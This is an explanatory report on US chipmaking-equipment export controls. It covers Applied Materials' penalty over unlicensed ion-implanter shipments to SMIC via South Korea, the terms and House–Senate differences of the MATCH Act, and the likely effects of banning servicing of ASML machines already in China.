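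Like Ball, they put diplomacy first. They wanted clear deadlines, after which the United States should be ready to act alone. It could, for example, ban the use of American components in chokepoint tools bound for China. This would put heavy pressure on ASML and Tokyo Electron because, according to McGuire, their advanced tools depend on components that only American companies make.

The lawmakers also wanted allies to restrict servicing across China "to the extent feasible" and asked for a briefing within a month on the administration's strategy and timetable. Baumgartner later offered the MATCH Act's provisions as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

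### Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea

Two days after the letter, Applied Materials announced that it would pay $252.5 million to settle a case over shipments to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the penalty as the second-highest in the bureau's history and the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

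The goods were ion implanters, machines that embed atoms in a wafer. Applied built their main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them to SMIC without a license until September 2020. On September 25, BIS notified Applied by letter that it now needed a license because of the risk of military use. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

Applied asked for licenses, but it also sped up a plan, discussed since the spring, to supply SMIC through South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes the route. After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and sent them, with the remaining parts, to Applied's South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary and a contractor finished and tested the equipment, and the subsidiary shipped it to SMIC. The day after the September letter,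 a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied made 54 unlicensed shipments this way, worth about $118 million. Two attempted shipments, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022, brought the total to $126 million. SMIC South, which later made the chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, was among the SMIC companies that received implanters from Applied after the listing. BIS did not say which chips SMIC made with the machines.

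The case depended on where the implanters were "made". US-origin goods need a license to go to a listed buyer, wherever they ship from. A foreign-made machine with American parts usually falls under the rules only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it, or if a foreign direct product rule applies. Applied's trade staff relied heavily on the hours of labor done in South Korea to conclude that the work there had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block when a shipment passed their checklist.

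Substantial transformation is a test from customs law, and it doesn't appear in the export rules. BIS found that the implanters were still American because production began in Gloucester and nearly all the parts came from there. Some modules had only been stored in South Korea. Because the machines weren't foreign-made, the 25% threshold didn't apply.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to its "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and BIS accepted in its order that the company had misunderstood them. Applied also admitted the conduct, so the violations are no longer just allegations.

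The internal messages that BIS quoted show why Applied was in a hurry. It stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Applied believed that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold, and one manager wrote that several were "knocking on their door". The messages, which were written before the current fight over the law, support the toolmakers' argument that unilateral controls hand sales to foreign rivals. Applied might have received its licenses if it had waited, because BIS usually approved the SMIC applications it decided under the lenient policy of 2020.

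The penalty equaled about 1% of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2022. Applied must also audit its China exports for 2026 and 2027, and BIS can ban its exports for three years if the company fails to pay or complete the audits. The compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left the company. The Justice Department, which handles criminal export cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without taking action, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

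Huizenga's subcommittee held a hearing on export enforcement on February 24. Huizenga began with a different case, a Reuters report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

The 54 shipments in the Applied case were worth about half of 1% of what the five toolmakers described by the Select Committee sold to China in fiscal 2022 alone. The committee had not alleged that any of the toolmakers' sales were illegal. Applied also kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed, and BIS did not charge it over those sales. The Affiliates Rule would have required licenses for such sales if listed SMIC companies owned at least half of the buyer.

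Selling an implanter actually made in South Korea might also have been legal at the time. According to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied companies could sell certain equipment to some listed Chinese fabs without a license until BIS wrote its new foreign direct product rules in December 2024. South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries, so Applied would now probably need an American license to ship an implanter from there to a fab marked "footnote 5", even if it built the whole machine in South Korea.

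## The MATCH Act as introduced in April 2026

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican who had signed the February letter to Rubio and Lutnick, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on April 2, 2026. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match a wider set of American controls on chipmaking tools. If they did not, US officials would have to apply those controls to the allies' companies.

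Five Republicans and five Democrats joined Baumgartner as original cosponsors. They included John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee, and Bill Huizenga, whose subcommittee had held the November hearing. In the Senate, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion bill on April 13. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cosponsored it.

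Moolenaar tied the bill to his committee's investigation. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) quotes him as saying the committee had documented how China "exploited loopholes in current export controls" to buy tools. The committee was more guarded in its report, writing only that Lam "may have" moved sales to substitute buyers.

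According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the bill addresses two problems. "Entity-based gaps" let Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries and front companies, and "allied asymmetry" means that allied companies sell and service tools that American companies can't. Both were among the committee's main complaints.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended version of the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). This section describes the original terms.

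### The deadlines

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the head of BIS and the Secretary of State would run the process together, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments. The clock starts when the bill becomes law:

- Immediately, they start negotiating with "allied supplier countries", meaning any country that makes covered equipment and isn't itself a country of concern.
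- By day 60, they send Congress a list of all covered equipment and all covered facilities. They repeat this review every year.
- By day 90, they brief Congress on the negotiations, the incentives they could offer, and which countries have not agreed.
- By day 150, they publish rules for American equipment and give their verdict on the allies. They must either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the required controls or name the ones that haven't.
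- By day 180, they certify to Congress that all the restricted sales and servicing need an American or allied license, and that officials will review applications under a policy of denial.

To pass, an ally would have to impose a country-wide control on covered equipment, or something with the same practical effect. It would also have to require a license to send anything to a covered facility, and refuse those licenses.

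US officials would have to write rules applying American controls to exports from each country that failed to comply. The rules would affect only the countries that officials named, so if the Netherlands had complied and Japan had not yet done so, Dutch companies would not face them. The House bill sets no date for these rules, although officials could not truthfully make the day-180 certification without them. It also sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

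Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and the officials certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward equivalent controls. But the extension doesn't apply to the day-180 certification. If officials used all 90 days, allies would have until day 240 to adopt controls, but officials would still have to certify on day 180 that the controls were in place.

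China could use that time to buy more equipment, because the bill does not freeze sales in the meantime. To get the extension, officials must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. At the 2024 rate of 90 a year, China could receive about 37 of ASML's immersion machines in 150 days and nearly 60 in 240, and more if ASML could speed up production.

Once an ally adopted matching controls, US officials could lift the American controls on that ally's exports. If they later found that the ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. The law would expire after five years.

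### Which tools the bill covers

The bill has a general test for equipment and a list of tools that officials must include whatever the test shows.

The test covers any chipmaking tool or component that no country of concern makes "in high volume" and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. This is the "chokepoint" idea from the February letter. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others from a list of countries under a US arms embargo.

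Officials would compare Chinese and foreign tools as they stood on the day the bill became law. Read literally, the bill would not lift restrictions on foreign toolmakers' sales if a Chinese competitor caught up in the third year. The Select Committee's exception for comparable Chinese tools had no such cutoff date.

Officials would have to include everything that already needs a license for all of China, along with four kinds of tool:

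- all DUV immersion lithography machines;
- deposition and etch tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through a chip and join stacked memory layers;
- cryogenic etch tools, which chill the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for flash memory;
- cobalt deposition tools, which lay down the metal for some of a chip's finest wiring.

The bill covers these four "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer with the next. It is one of the measures that separate ASML's restricted immersion models from the NXT:1980i, a distinction the bill would remove.

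The bill also covers everything under control numbers 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials decide that a particular item fails the general test. BIS now restricts the 3B993 tools only for particular fabs, but under the bill officials would have to justify leaving any of them off the country-wide list.

The bill imposes a policy of denial for all covered equipment, which is stricter than the presumption of denial the Select Committee had asked for. An applicant could not get a license by showing good reason. The amended text of late April reverted to a presumption of denial for facilities (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

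### Which facilities the bill covers

A facility can be covered because of what it makes or because of whom it is connected to.

The bill covers any fab that makes advanced chips in a country of concern, unless the fab existed when the bill becomes law and a company from outside those countries still owns and operates it. American rules already restrict most sales to such fabs.

The bill covers any facility that "is or ever has been" owned or controlled by certain companies, shares an owner with them, or manufactures at their direction. The companies are Huawei, Hua Hong, every Chinese toolmaker, and a group that the House bill identifies only by citing section 5949 of a law it doesn't name. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) identifies that law as the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023, and ChinaTalk takes the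 citation to mean SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The bill also counts these companies' subsidiaries, affiliates, successors, and partners in joint ventures or joint research.

*MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the bill adds restrictions on Hua Hong and CXMT "for the first time". This is true only of restrictions that publicly name them, since by late April BIS also controlled sales to CXMT's advanced lines and to at least one Hua Hong plant.

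For chipmakers already on the Entity List, the bill would mainly change the licensing policy. McGuire told Congress that several listed subsidiaries, including SMIC Tianjin and YMTC's affiliate XMC, faced more permissive licensing policies than their parents and could still receive equipment. The bill would put them all under the same policy of denial, ending the lenient licensing that the Select Committee had documented for SMIC.

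The common-ownership rule would also cover sister companies, which the Affiliates Rule left out. SwaySure shares an owner with the toolmaker SiCarrier, so the bill would cover SwaySure's fab even if BIS did not know the company existed.

The bill sets no minimum stake, so it is unclear how far this definition reaches. If officials treated the Chinese state as a common owner, the bill would cover nearly all of the state-owned companies that provide most of the toolmakers' China revenue, including some that make only the oldest kinds of chips. If they required a shared owner closer to the business, such as one city's investment fund, it would cover far fewer companies.

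This part of the definition also does not require a facility to be in China. The rules for American equipment apply only to covered facilities in countries of concern, but the rules that officials would impose on an uncooperative ally's exports apply to "any covered facility". That could include a chipmaker in Europe or Southeast Asia that has a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. The sponsors' summaries describe only Chinese facilities, so the broader wording may be loose drafting.

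### How American law would reach a foreign machine

The controls on facilities cover every "applicable item", which means anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules. A foreign-made product qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

- it is the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or comes from a plant that is;
- it contains more than zero percent controlled American content;
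- it contains a chip that someone presumably designed or made with American technology or equipment.

The bill would lower the usual threshold of 25% controlled American content to a single controlled part. The condition about chips comes from the presumption BIS adopted in December 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore already has most of the legal theory it would need. It has applied that theory narrowly, excluding exports from 33 countries and limiting the rule for "footnote 5" companies to specified types of chipmaking equipment. When it issued the rule, BIS explained that it also reviews applications to supply those companies case by case if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job. For a country that failed the day-150 test, the bill would remove the exclusion, extend the control on covered facilities to every kind of item, and end the case-by-case review.

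Officials could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine or restrict the American components that go into it. ASML's immersion machines, for example, need excimer lasers, and one supplier is Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. BIS could forbid Cymer to supply lasers for any machine bound for China. That order would be easier to enforce than a claim over the whole machine, because Cymer is in the United States.

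ChinaTalk writes that the US government could fine a foreign company that ignored American rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML and Tokyo Electron could hardly risk losing access to that technology.

The controls would also apply to servicing, which the bill defines broadly enough to include training and remote software updates.

### The House and Senate bills

ChinaTalk describes the two versions as identical in substance and different mainly in tone, with the Senate bill putting more weight on "positive incentives" for allies. The two texts share most of their machinery, but several of the differences would affect what companies could sell:

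| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | After five years | None |
| What the 90-day extension can delay | Rules for American equipment and the verdict on allies | Only the verdict on allies |
| Chinese output needed to exempt a tool | "High volume", not defined | Enough for 75% of demand from all countries of concern |
| "Comparable" capabilities | Not defined | Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing, or more willing, to use the Chinese tool |
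| Control numbers presumed covered | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | 3B993 |
| Facilities that a named company used to own | Covered | Not covered on that ground alone |

The Senate's definitions would make it very hard to exempt a tool. Chinese toolmakers held about 35% of their home market overall in 2025, less than half the share required to exempt a tool. A Chinese tool would also have to be good enough for advanced chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States to choose it.

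The Senate bill, however, makes it easier for an administration to avoid a confrontation with allies. The House bill requires officials to impose American controls on every country they can't certify. Before officials impose controls under the Senate bill, they must certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay "would materially undermine" national security, and the bill doesn't require them to impose anything if they decline to do so.

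The 90-day extension could also put American companies at a temporary disadvantage under the Senate bill, the kind of imbalance the sponsors say they want to end. New restrictions on American companies would start by day 150, while companies in an allied country with an extension could keep selling until day 240.

### An ASML immersion machine for Hua Hong

Suppose Hua Hong had ordered an NXT:1980i in April 2026 to make 28 nm chips. BIS had not put Hua Hong on the Entity List, and ASML did not need an American license to ship this model from the Netherlands to a fab making older chips. The Dutch government would have decided whether ASML could ship the machine.

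The bill would block the sale on two grounds. It would ban sales of DUV immersion tools, including this machine, to any Chinese buyer, and it would ban sales of all tools to the companies it names, which include Hua Hong.

ASML could still deliver the machine before the new controls took effect. By day 150, the Dutch government would have to show that it now refused such exports. If it did, it would block the sale itself, and American law would not be involved. Otherwise, US officials would name the Netherlands and write a rule covering the machine, which counts as an applicable item because it contains chips. ASML would then need an American license, which BIS would be required to refuse. The bill makes no exception for contracts already signed.

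The two grounds can give different results for dry lithography machines. The bill does not name these machines, so officials would have to decide whether China makes comparable ones in high volume. Hua Hong could not buy one whatever they decided, but another Chinese fab with no connection to the listed companies could buy one if officials left dry machines off the list.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that the country-wide ban would also cover Nikon's immersion machines, so Hua Hong could not buy them from Japan instead.

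### A Lam etch tool for an unlisted fab

The second buyer is a privately owned Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars and isn't on any list. It wants a Lam etcher that cuts holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. The etcher is a 3B993 tool, and Lam can now sell it to the fab without a license.

Under the bill, the etcher is presumed to be covered. By day 150, Lam would need a license and BIS would refuse it, unless officials had decided that China makes comparable etchers in high volume. Lam could argue that China does, citing Chinese companies' 40% share of their home market for etching and thin-film deposition tools. Officials could accept or reject that argument under the House bill, but a 40% share would not be enough under the Senate bill.

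Even if officials took the etcher off the list, Lam would still have to find out whom the fab worked with. Chinese fabs often help domestic toolmakers test and improve their machines. If this fab had a joint development agreement with a Chinese etcher company, it would be a covered facility, and Lam could not sell it even a spare part. Fabs would therefore have a reason to avoid such agreements if they wanted to keep their foreign suppliers, but to sign more if they expected to lose those suppliers anyway.

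It also matters where Lam builds the tool. The American rules due by day 150 cover "U.S.-origin" equipment in the House bill and equipment "produced in the United States" in the Senate bill. If Lam built the etcher in Malaysia, the sale might depend on Malaysia's own controls, because Malaysia would count as an allied supplier country if it makes covered equipment, and would then have to pass the day-150 test like the Netherlands and Japan.

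The bill could affect a lot of trade. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. Those figures suggest that the companies were supplying more of their Chinese customers from factories in other countries.

### A tool for an existing Korean-owned fab

Samsung and SK Hynix both own memory fabs in China. The bill would not block either company from buying a new etcher from Tokyo Electron for a fab that already exists when the bill becomes law. The country-wide controls exclude exports to such a fab as long as its owner, operator and ultimate parent are based outside the countries of concern. The fab also would not count as a covered facility under the definition that applies to advanced production. Existing licensing requirements would remain.

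The exemption applies to the fab rather than the company. If Samsung built a new fab beside it after the bill became law, the new fab could not receive covered equipment, and if it made advanced chips, it would be a covered facility under the House bill. The bill doesn't specify whether a new production line inside an old fab counts as part of that fab. If Samsung sold the exempt fab to a Chinese company, the exemption would end.

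The bill also leaves unclear whether its exemption for American- and allied-controlled fabs covers servicing. The definition of country-wide controls restricts both exports and servicing, but the exemption mentions only exports. Ricketts's office describes these fabs as exempt from both, which is presumably what the sponsors meant. Without explicit wording, a Tokyo Electron engineer could not be sure that repairing a covered machine in a Korean-owned fab was allowed.

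The House bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from the part of the covered facility definition based on advanced production, but not from the part based on connections. Officials could therefore treat a Korean-owned fab as a covered facility if it had a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker to work on a new machine.

### The committee's recommendations and the bill

The sponsors built the bill around the first recommendation of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which was to bring allied controls into line with American ones. Like the committee, they preferred to try diplomacy before asserting American jurisdiction, but they added a deadline. McGuire, who had wanted to suspend the allies' exemptions immediately, endorsed the bill anyway.

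The MATCH Act left out the committee's broadest proposal, a ban on every tool that can handle 300 mm wafers. The omission matters most for ordinary machines outside the named categories. BIS would have restricted a basic 300 mm etcher under the committee's plan because of its wafer size, but under the bill officials would first have to decide that China has no comparable machine in high volume. With the Senate's definitions, they might still restrict most 300 mm tools and some tools for smaller wafers, but the result would depend on thousands of technical and commercial details that a company could dispute.

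The committee had also asked for country-wide control of everything under 3B994, which the bill does not mention, and for logic chipmakers producing at 45 nm or below to be added to the Entity List. The bill has no such threshold and instead covers producers of older chips by name or connection. Hua Hong would therefore lose access to tools for even its oldest lines. A Chinese company making 40 nm chips that was neither named nor connected could still buy any tool not on the equipment list.

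The bill goes further than the committee's report in restricting supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The committee wanted to restrict the most important components, but the bill would deny every applicable item, including common parts, to every Chinese toolmaker's facilities. The House bill also names ten of these companies, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE, in an opening statement of Congress's views that has no legal force.

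The committee had suggested restricting servicing indirectly, through General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars people from dealing in illegally exported goods. It wanted BIS to announce that advanced Chinese fabs had probably acquired some of their equipment through illegal exports, or would probably use it to break the rules, so that anyone servicing it would need a license. The bill would require the license directly, and it drops the committee's suggestion that BIS might grant one for some lithography machines.

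The bill leaves out proposals for location tracking, factory inspections, money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, support for the toolmakers and a general ban on using Chinese tools in fabs abroad. BIS would have to use its existing staff to identify every covered facility in China and trace each facility's owners and research partners.

Tom's Hardware and ChinaTalk both emphasize that the bill would move decisions from the executive branch to Congress. A president could no longer license immersion machines for SMIC as part of a trade deal, or suspend the restriction as the Trump administration suspended the Affiliates Rule. That would be a real change for the named tools and companies, although the House bill would last only five years. For everything else, officials would still decide what counts as comparable, who counts as connected and whether an ally's controls have the same practical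 effect. Those decisions would be hard to challenge in court because the House bill also carries over an exemption from the usual law on rulemaking and judicial review. ChinaTalk thought the administration might be able to bargain with China over how strictly it interpreted and enforced the law.

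## What a servicing ban would do to tools already in China

The MATCH Act would restrict servicing as well as sales of new equipment, because a sales ban alone would leave Chinese fabs with the machines they already own. Supporters expect those machines to fail without their makers' engineers and parts, while opponents expect Chinese technicians to take over the servicing.

The debate is mostly about ASML's immersion machines, which China would find hardest to replace. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese fabs have 343 of them (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous essay (@lithos_graphein, 2026), puts the number in operation at about 350, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts it at more than 300. These counts may share a source, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

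### What the engineers do

Chipmaking tools need almost constant upkeep. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk. DUV machines also need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives that interval, citing CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

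A lithography machine has to line up each layer almost exactly with the one below. The stage that carries the wafer loses accuracy as it wears, and the laser eventually needs replacing. Fabs making 7 nm chips by multipatterning can tolerate much less misalignment than fabs making older chips, because every extra exposure can add to it. They also use their machines more heavily. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, so they lose more output when a machine is down.

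Etching is easier to keep going. Plasma erodes the parts inside an etch chamber, so technicians change them often, but a fab can usually shut down one etcher while others run. It may also be able to buy a Chinese replacement.

Inspection tools fail less visibly. If one drifts out of calibration, a fab can keep processing wafers, but its engineers may miss defects and go on making bad chips. KLA, the American specialist in these tools, already needs a license to service them in advanced Chinese fabs.

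### Who may service what today

American engineers already need a license to repair any tool in an advanced Chinese fab, under the US-persons rule of October 2022. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers may have been getting around that rule until a new foreign direct product rule covered them in December 2024.

The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, including models they can no longer sell there, ChinaTalk writes. The Netherlands came close to changing this in 2024. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government would let ASML's licenses to maintain its best immersion machines and supply parts for them expire at the end of that year. ASML nonetheless kept a servicing business in China. It is allowed to do basic maintenance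 but not upgrades that improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

ASML's 2024 annual report highlights seven repair centers, including one in Beijing. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited news reports that ASML was substantially upgrading the Beijing center. The committee also found that in 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licenses to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two of the fabs that lawmakers had linked to Huawei. BIS approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. The two fabs may still have received support, because ASML could generally ship parts from the Netherlands without BIS approval.

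The committee thought ASML was doing its best to maintain the equipment at Huawei's leading fabs, which work closely with SiCarrier, a Chinese competitor of ASML. The committee did not explain why ASML needed American licenses for two customers that BIS did not add to the Entity List until December 2024.

### The bill's definition and General Prohibition 10

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) defines servicing as any work on equipment or components, in person or remote. Its examples include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and passing on good maintenance practice. A video call in which a Tokyo Electron engineer in Japan explained how to clean a chamber would therefore count as servicing.

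As introduced, the bill would require a license for all such work on any applicable item in a covered facility, and officials would have to refuse the license. The sponsors softened the mandatory refusal in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The restriction would cover tools of any age, including both a 15-year-old etcher in one of Hua Hong's oldest lines and an immersion machine at SMIC. For equipment on the country-wide list, it would also apply to fabs with no connection to the named companies, unless they qualified for the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs.

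The Select Committee's alternative was for BIS to issue guidance under General Prohibition 10, the existing rule against servicing or otherwise dealing in goods tied to a past or expected export violation. The committee gave two reasons why the rule probably applies to advanced Chinese fabs:

- They have probably acquired some equipment illegally. Since December 2024, for example, Chinese toolmakers have needed a US license to transfer many kinds of tools to restricted entities.
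- They will probably make chips illegally. A Chinese fab needs a US license to make any chip for Huawei, and the committee wrote that SMIC was reportedly making Huawei's Ascend processors without one.

If SMIC asked a Dutch engineer to repair an immersion machine it had bought legally, the first reason would not apply, so BIS would have to rely on the second, that the repair would help SMIC make unlicensed chips for Huawei. BIS would also have to treat the Dutch machine as subject to American rules, which it could do because of the chips inside. The committee would have let BIS license such a repair only if it was necessary to protect the integrity of the controlled machine.

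Chiu (2026) likewise argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that existing rules let the United States respond to servicing. BIS could issue guidance much faster than Congress could pass a law, but a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly.

Under the American Enterprise Institute's proposal, ASML would have to stop servicing any DUV machine in China above a technical threshold, whoever owned it, but could keep servicing less capable ones. This would extend the ban to the more capable machines at unlisted fabs and exempt many of the older tools that the bill would cover at SMIC and Hua Hong. It would still affect 28 nm lines, because they use some of the same immersion machines as 7 nm lines.

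### After the Americans left YMTC

American toolmakers already pulled their staff out of YMTC and other Chinese fabs once, when the US-persons rule took effect. The American machines stayed, as did engineers from foreign competitors such as Tokyo Electron. Lofgren and Padilla say Tokyo Electron soon replaced Lam at YMTC.

YMTC and SMIC both continued production. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP still described YMTC as China's largest maker of flash memory. SMIC made Huawei's 7 nm phone chip within a year of the rule and has since moved to a denser process.

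The withdrawal may still have reduced the fabs' output substantially. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the other controls, because BIS restricted sales of American tools to advanced fabs in the same month and put YMTC on the Entity List in December. If the foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers kept supporting Chinese customers until late 2024, the fabs also had more American help than one would expect from the rule.

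The episode is better evidence about etching, deposition and inspection tools than about lithography tools. YMTC could turn to Tokyo Electron when Lam left, and ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers could keep working because the rule applied only to Americans. If ASML had to leave, no other foreign company could easily replace it. Nikon also makes immersion machines, but the bill would restrict it too.

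### How long the machines would last

Forecasts of an early breakdown are common but rest on little published evidence. The 2024 Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* said the machines might become inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. ASML went on servicing machines in China, so the forecast was never tested. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the tools to stop working within a year, but it neither names them nor explains their reasoning. Problems might begin when a machine misses its six-month service, but it may keep running with lower accuracy.

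ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. In November 2026 he told a forum attended by a senior State Department official that the machines would keep running if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over repairs, according to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Fouquet knows the machines far better than most people in this debate, but he also has a commercial reason to tell Washington that a ban would fail.

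Many of the people who would take over servicing are already in China. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. These engineers could do much the same work directly for a fab, probably for more money. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands for some jobs, and fabs would find their skills harder to replace.

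Chinese fabs have also begun to modify ASML machines without the company's help. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that they had bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them. Improving a machine's alignment is at least as demanding as restoring it, so this is the best evidence that some fabs could do their own repairs, though it doesn't show that they could repair hundreds of machines at once. TrendForce relayed a report that an attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine had allegedly gone wrong, which suggested that Chinese engineers risked destroying valuable equipment.

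A shortage of parts may be a bigger problem than a shortage of service staff. An immersion machine's excimer laser usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk thought the bill left it unclear whether these companies could keep delivering lasers after ASML left. The original House text seems stricter, because it restricts every applicable item bound for a covered facility, and a Cymer laser is plainly one. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorized vendors already sell copies of many other parts. A ban would also affect a fab with a year's stock of lasers and sensors much later than one that orders them as needed, and the bill would give fabs at least 150 days to build up such a stock.

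Many of the machines are fairly new. Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. If most of that money went to immersion machines at $60–90 million each, about half of the estimated 343 are less than three years old and should have relatively little wear.

China also has many more immersion machines than it needs for AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one machine could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. It also calculates that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, a dozen or so of which need two to four passes, so each wafer needs roughly 90–120 passes. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even if every step used an immersion machine, SMIC would need only about 30 machines running nonstop, or 60–70 running at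 half that rate.

This estimate is crude, and memory makers need immersion machines too, but it suggests that China could lose most of its fleet before it had to stop making advanced logic chips. Fabs could take parts from machines on 28 nm lines to keep the 7 nm lines running, as long as the models were similar enough. A servicing ban might therefore reduce the supply of ordinary chips well before it reduced Huawei's supply of AI processors.

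Chinese-made machines could not make up for a sudden loss of ASML's. A state-backed company in Shanghai aims to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Those 25 machines would replace about 7% of the estimated ASML fleet, and Chiu writes that the Chinese models aren't yet ready for production. UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of such machines in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. China would therefore face a severe shortage if ASML's machines failed within a year, but Chinese replacements might arrive in time if technicians could keep most of the machines running for five years.

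### Learning from the machines

Critics also argue that a ban could speed up the development of Chinese tools, IO+ reports, because chipmakers might take apart, modify and copy the ASML machines they already have. A fab that relies on ASML for support has a reason not to dismantle its machines. Without that support, it would have less to lose and would need to learn how the machines work anyway. 快科技 adds that once Chinese fabs could maintain the machines themselves, they would keep that ability even if Washington later lifted the ban.

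Chiu argues the opposite, that allied and American servicing is speeding up China's work on its own immersion machines. This could happen because, as the Select Committee argued, Chinese toolmakers learn from working production lines, which ASML's engineers help keep running. Both effects are plausible. A ban would give Chinese engineers more reason to study ASML's machines, but if production fell sharply, it would leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer good lines on which to test their own machines.

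### What the toolmakers and their customers would lose

ASML would also lose much of its knowledge of how its machines in China are running, according to 快科技's account of Fouquet's argument. That knowledge could help export officials only if ASML shared it and its staff could tell what a fab was making. That knowledge hasn't stopped SMIC from making 7 nm chips on ASML equipment. But the Select Committee itself wanted toolmakers to inspect fabs regularly to check that the tools China could still buy were not making restricted chips, and toolmakers couldn't do that if their engineers could no longer enter the fabs.

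The risk to older chips is more immediate. SMIC and Hua Hong make large numbers of them, and the original bill would cover all their fabs. Ball (2025) told Congress that the pandemic shortages of cars and appliances came largely from a lack of older chips, not advanced ones. He was warning against depending on China for older chips, but countries that already do could face similar shortages if a ban shut down Chinese lines.

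The House Select Committee on the CCP suggested an exemption for servicing existing low-risk legacy lines, but the bill as introduced has none. Such an exemption would require officials to decide which lines qualified and stop fabs from moving parts from those lines to advanced ones. Observers cited by Faisal say Washington might still grant some servicing licenses, because a major disruption to Chinese chip production could raise prices worldwide.

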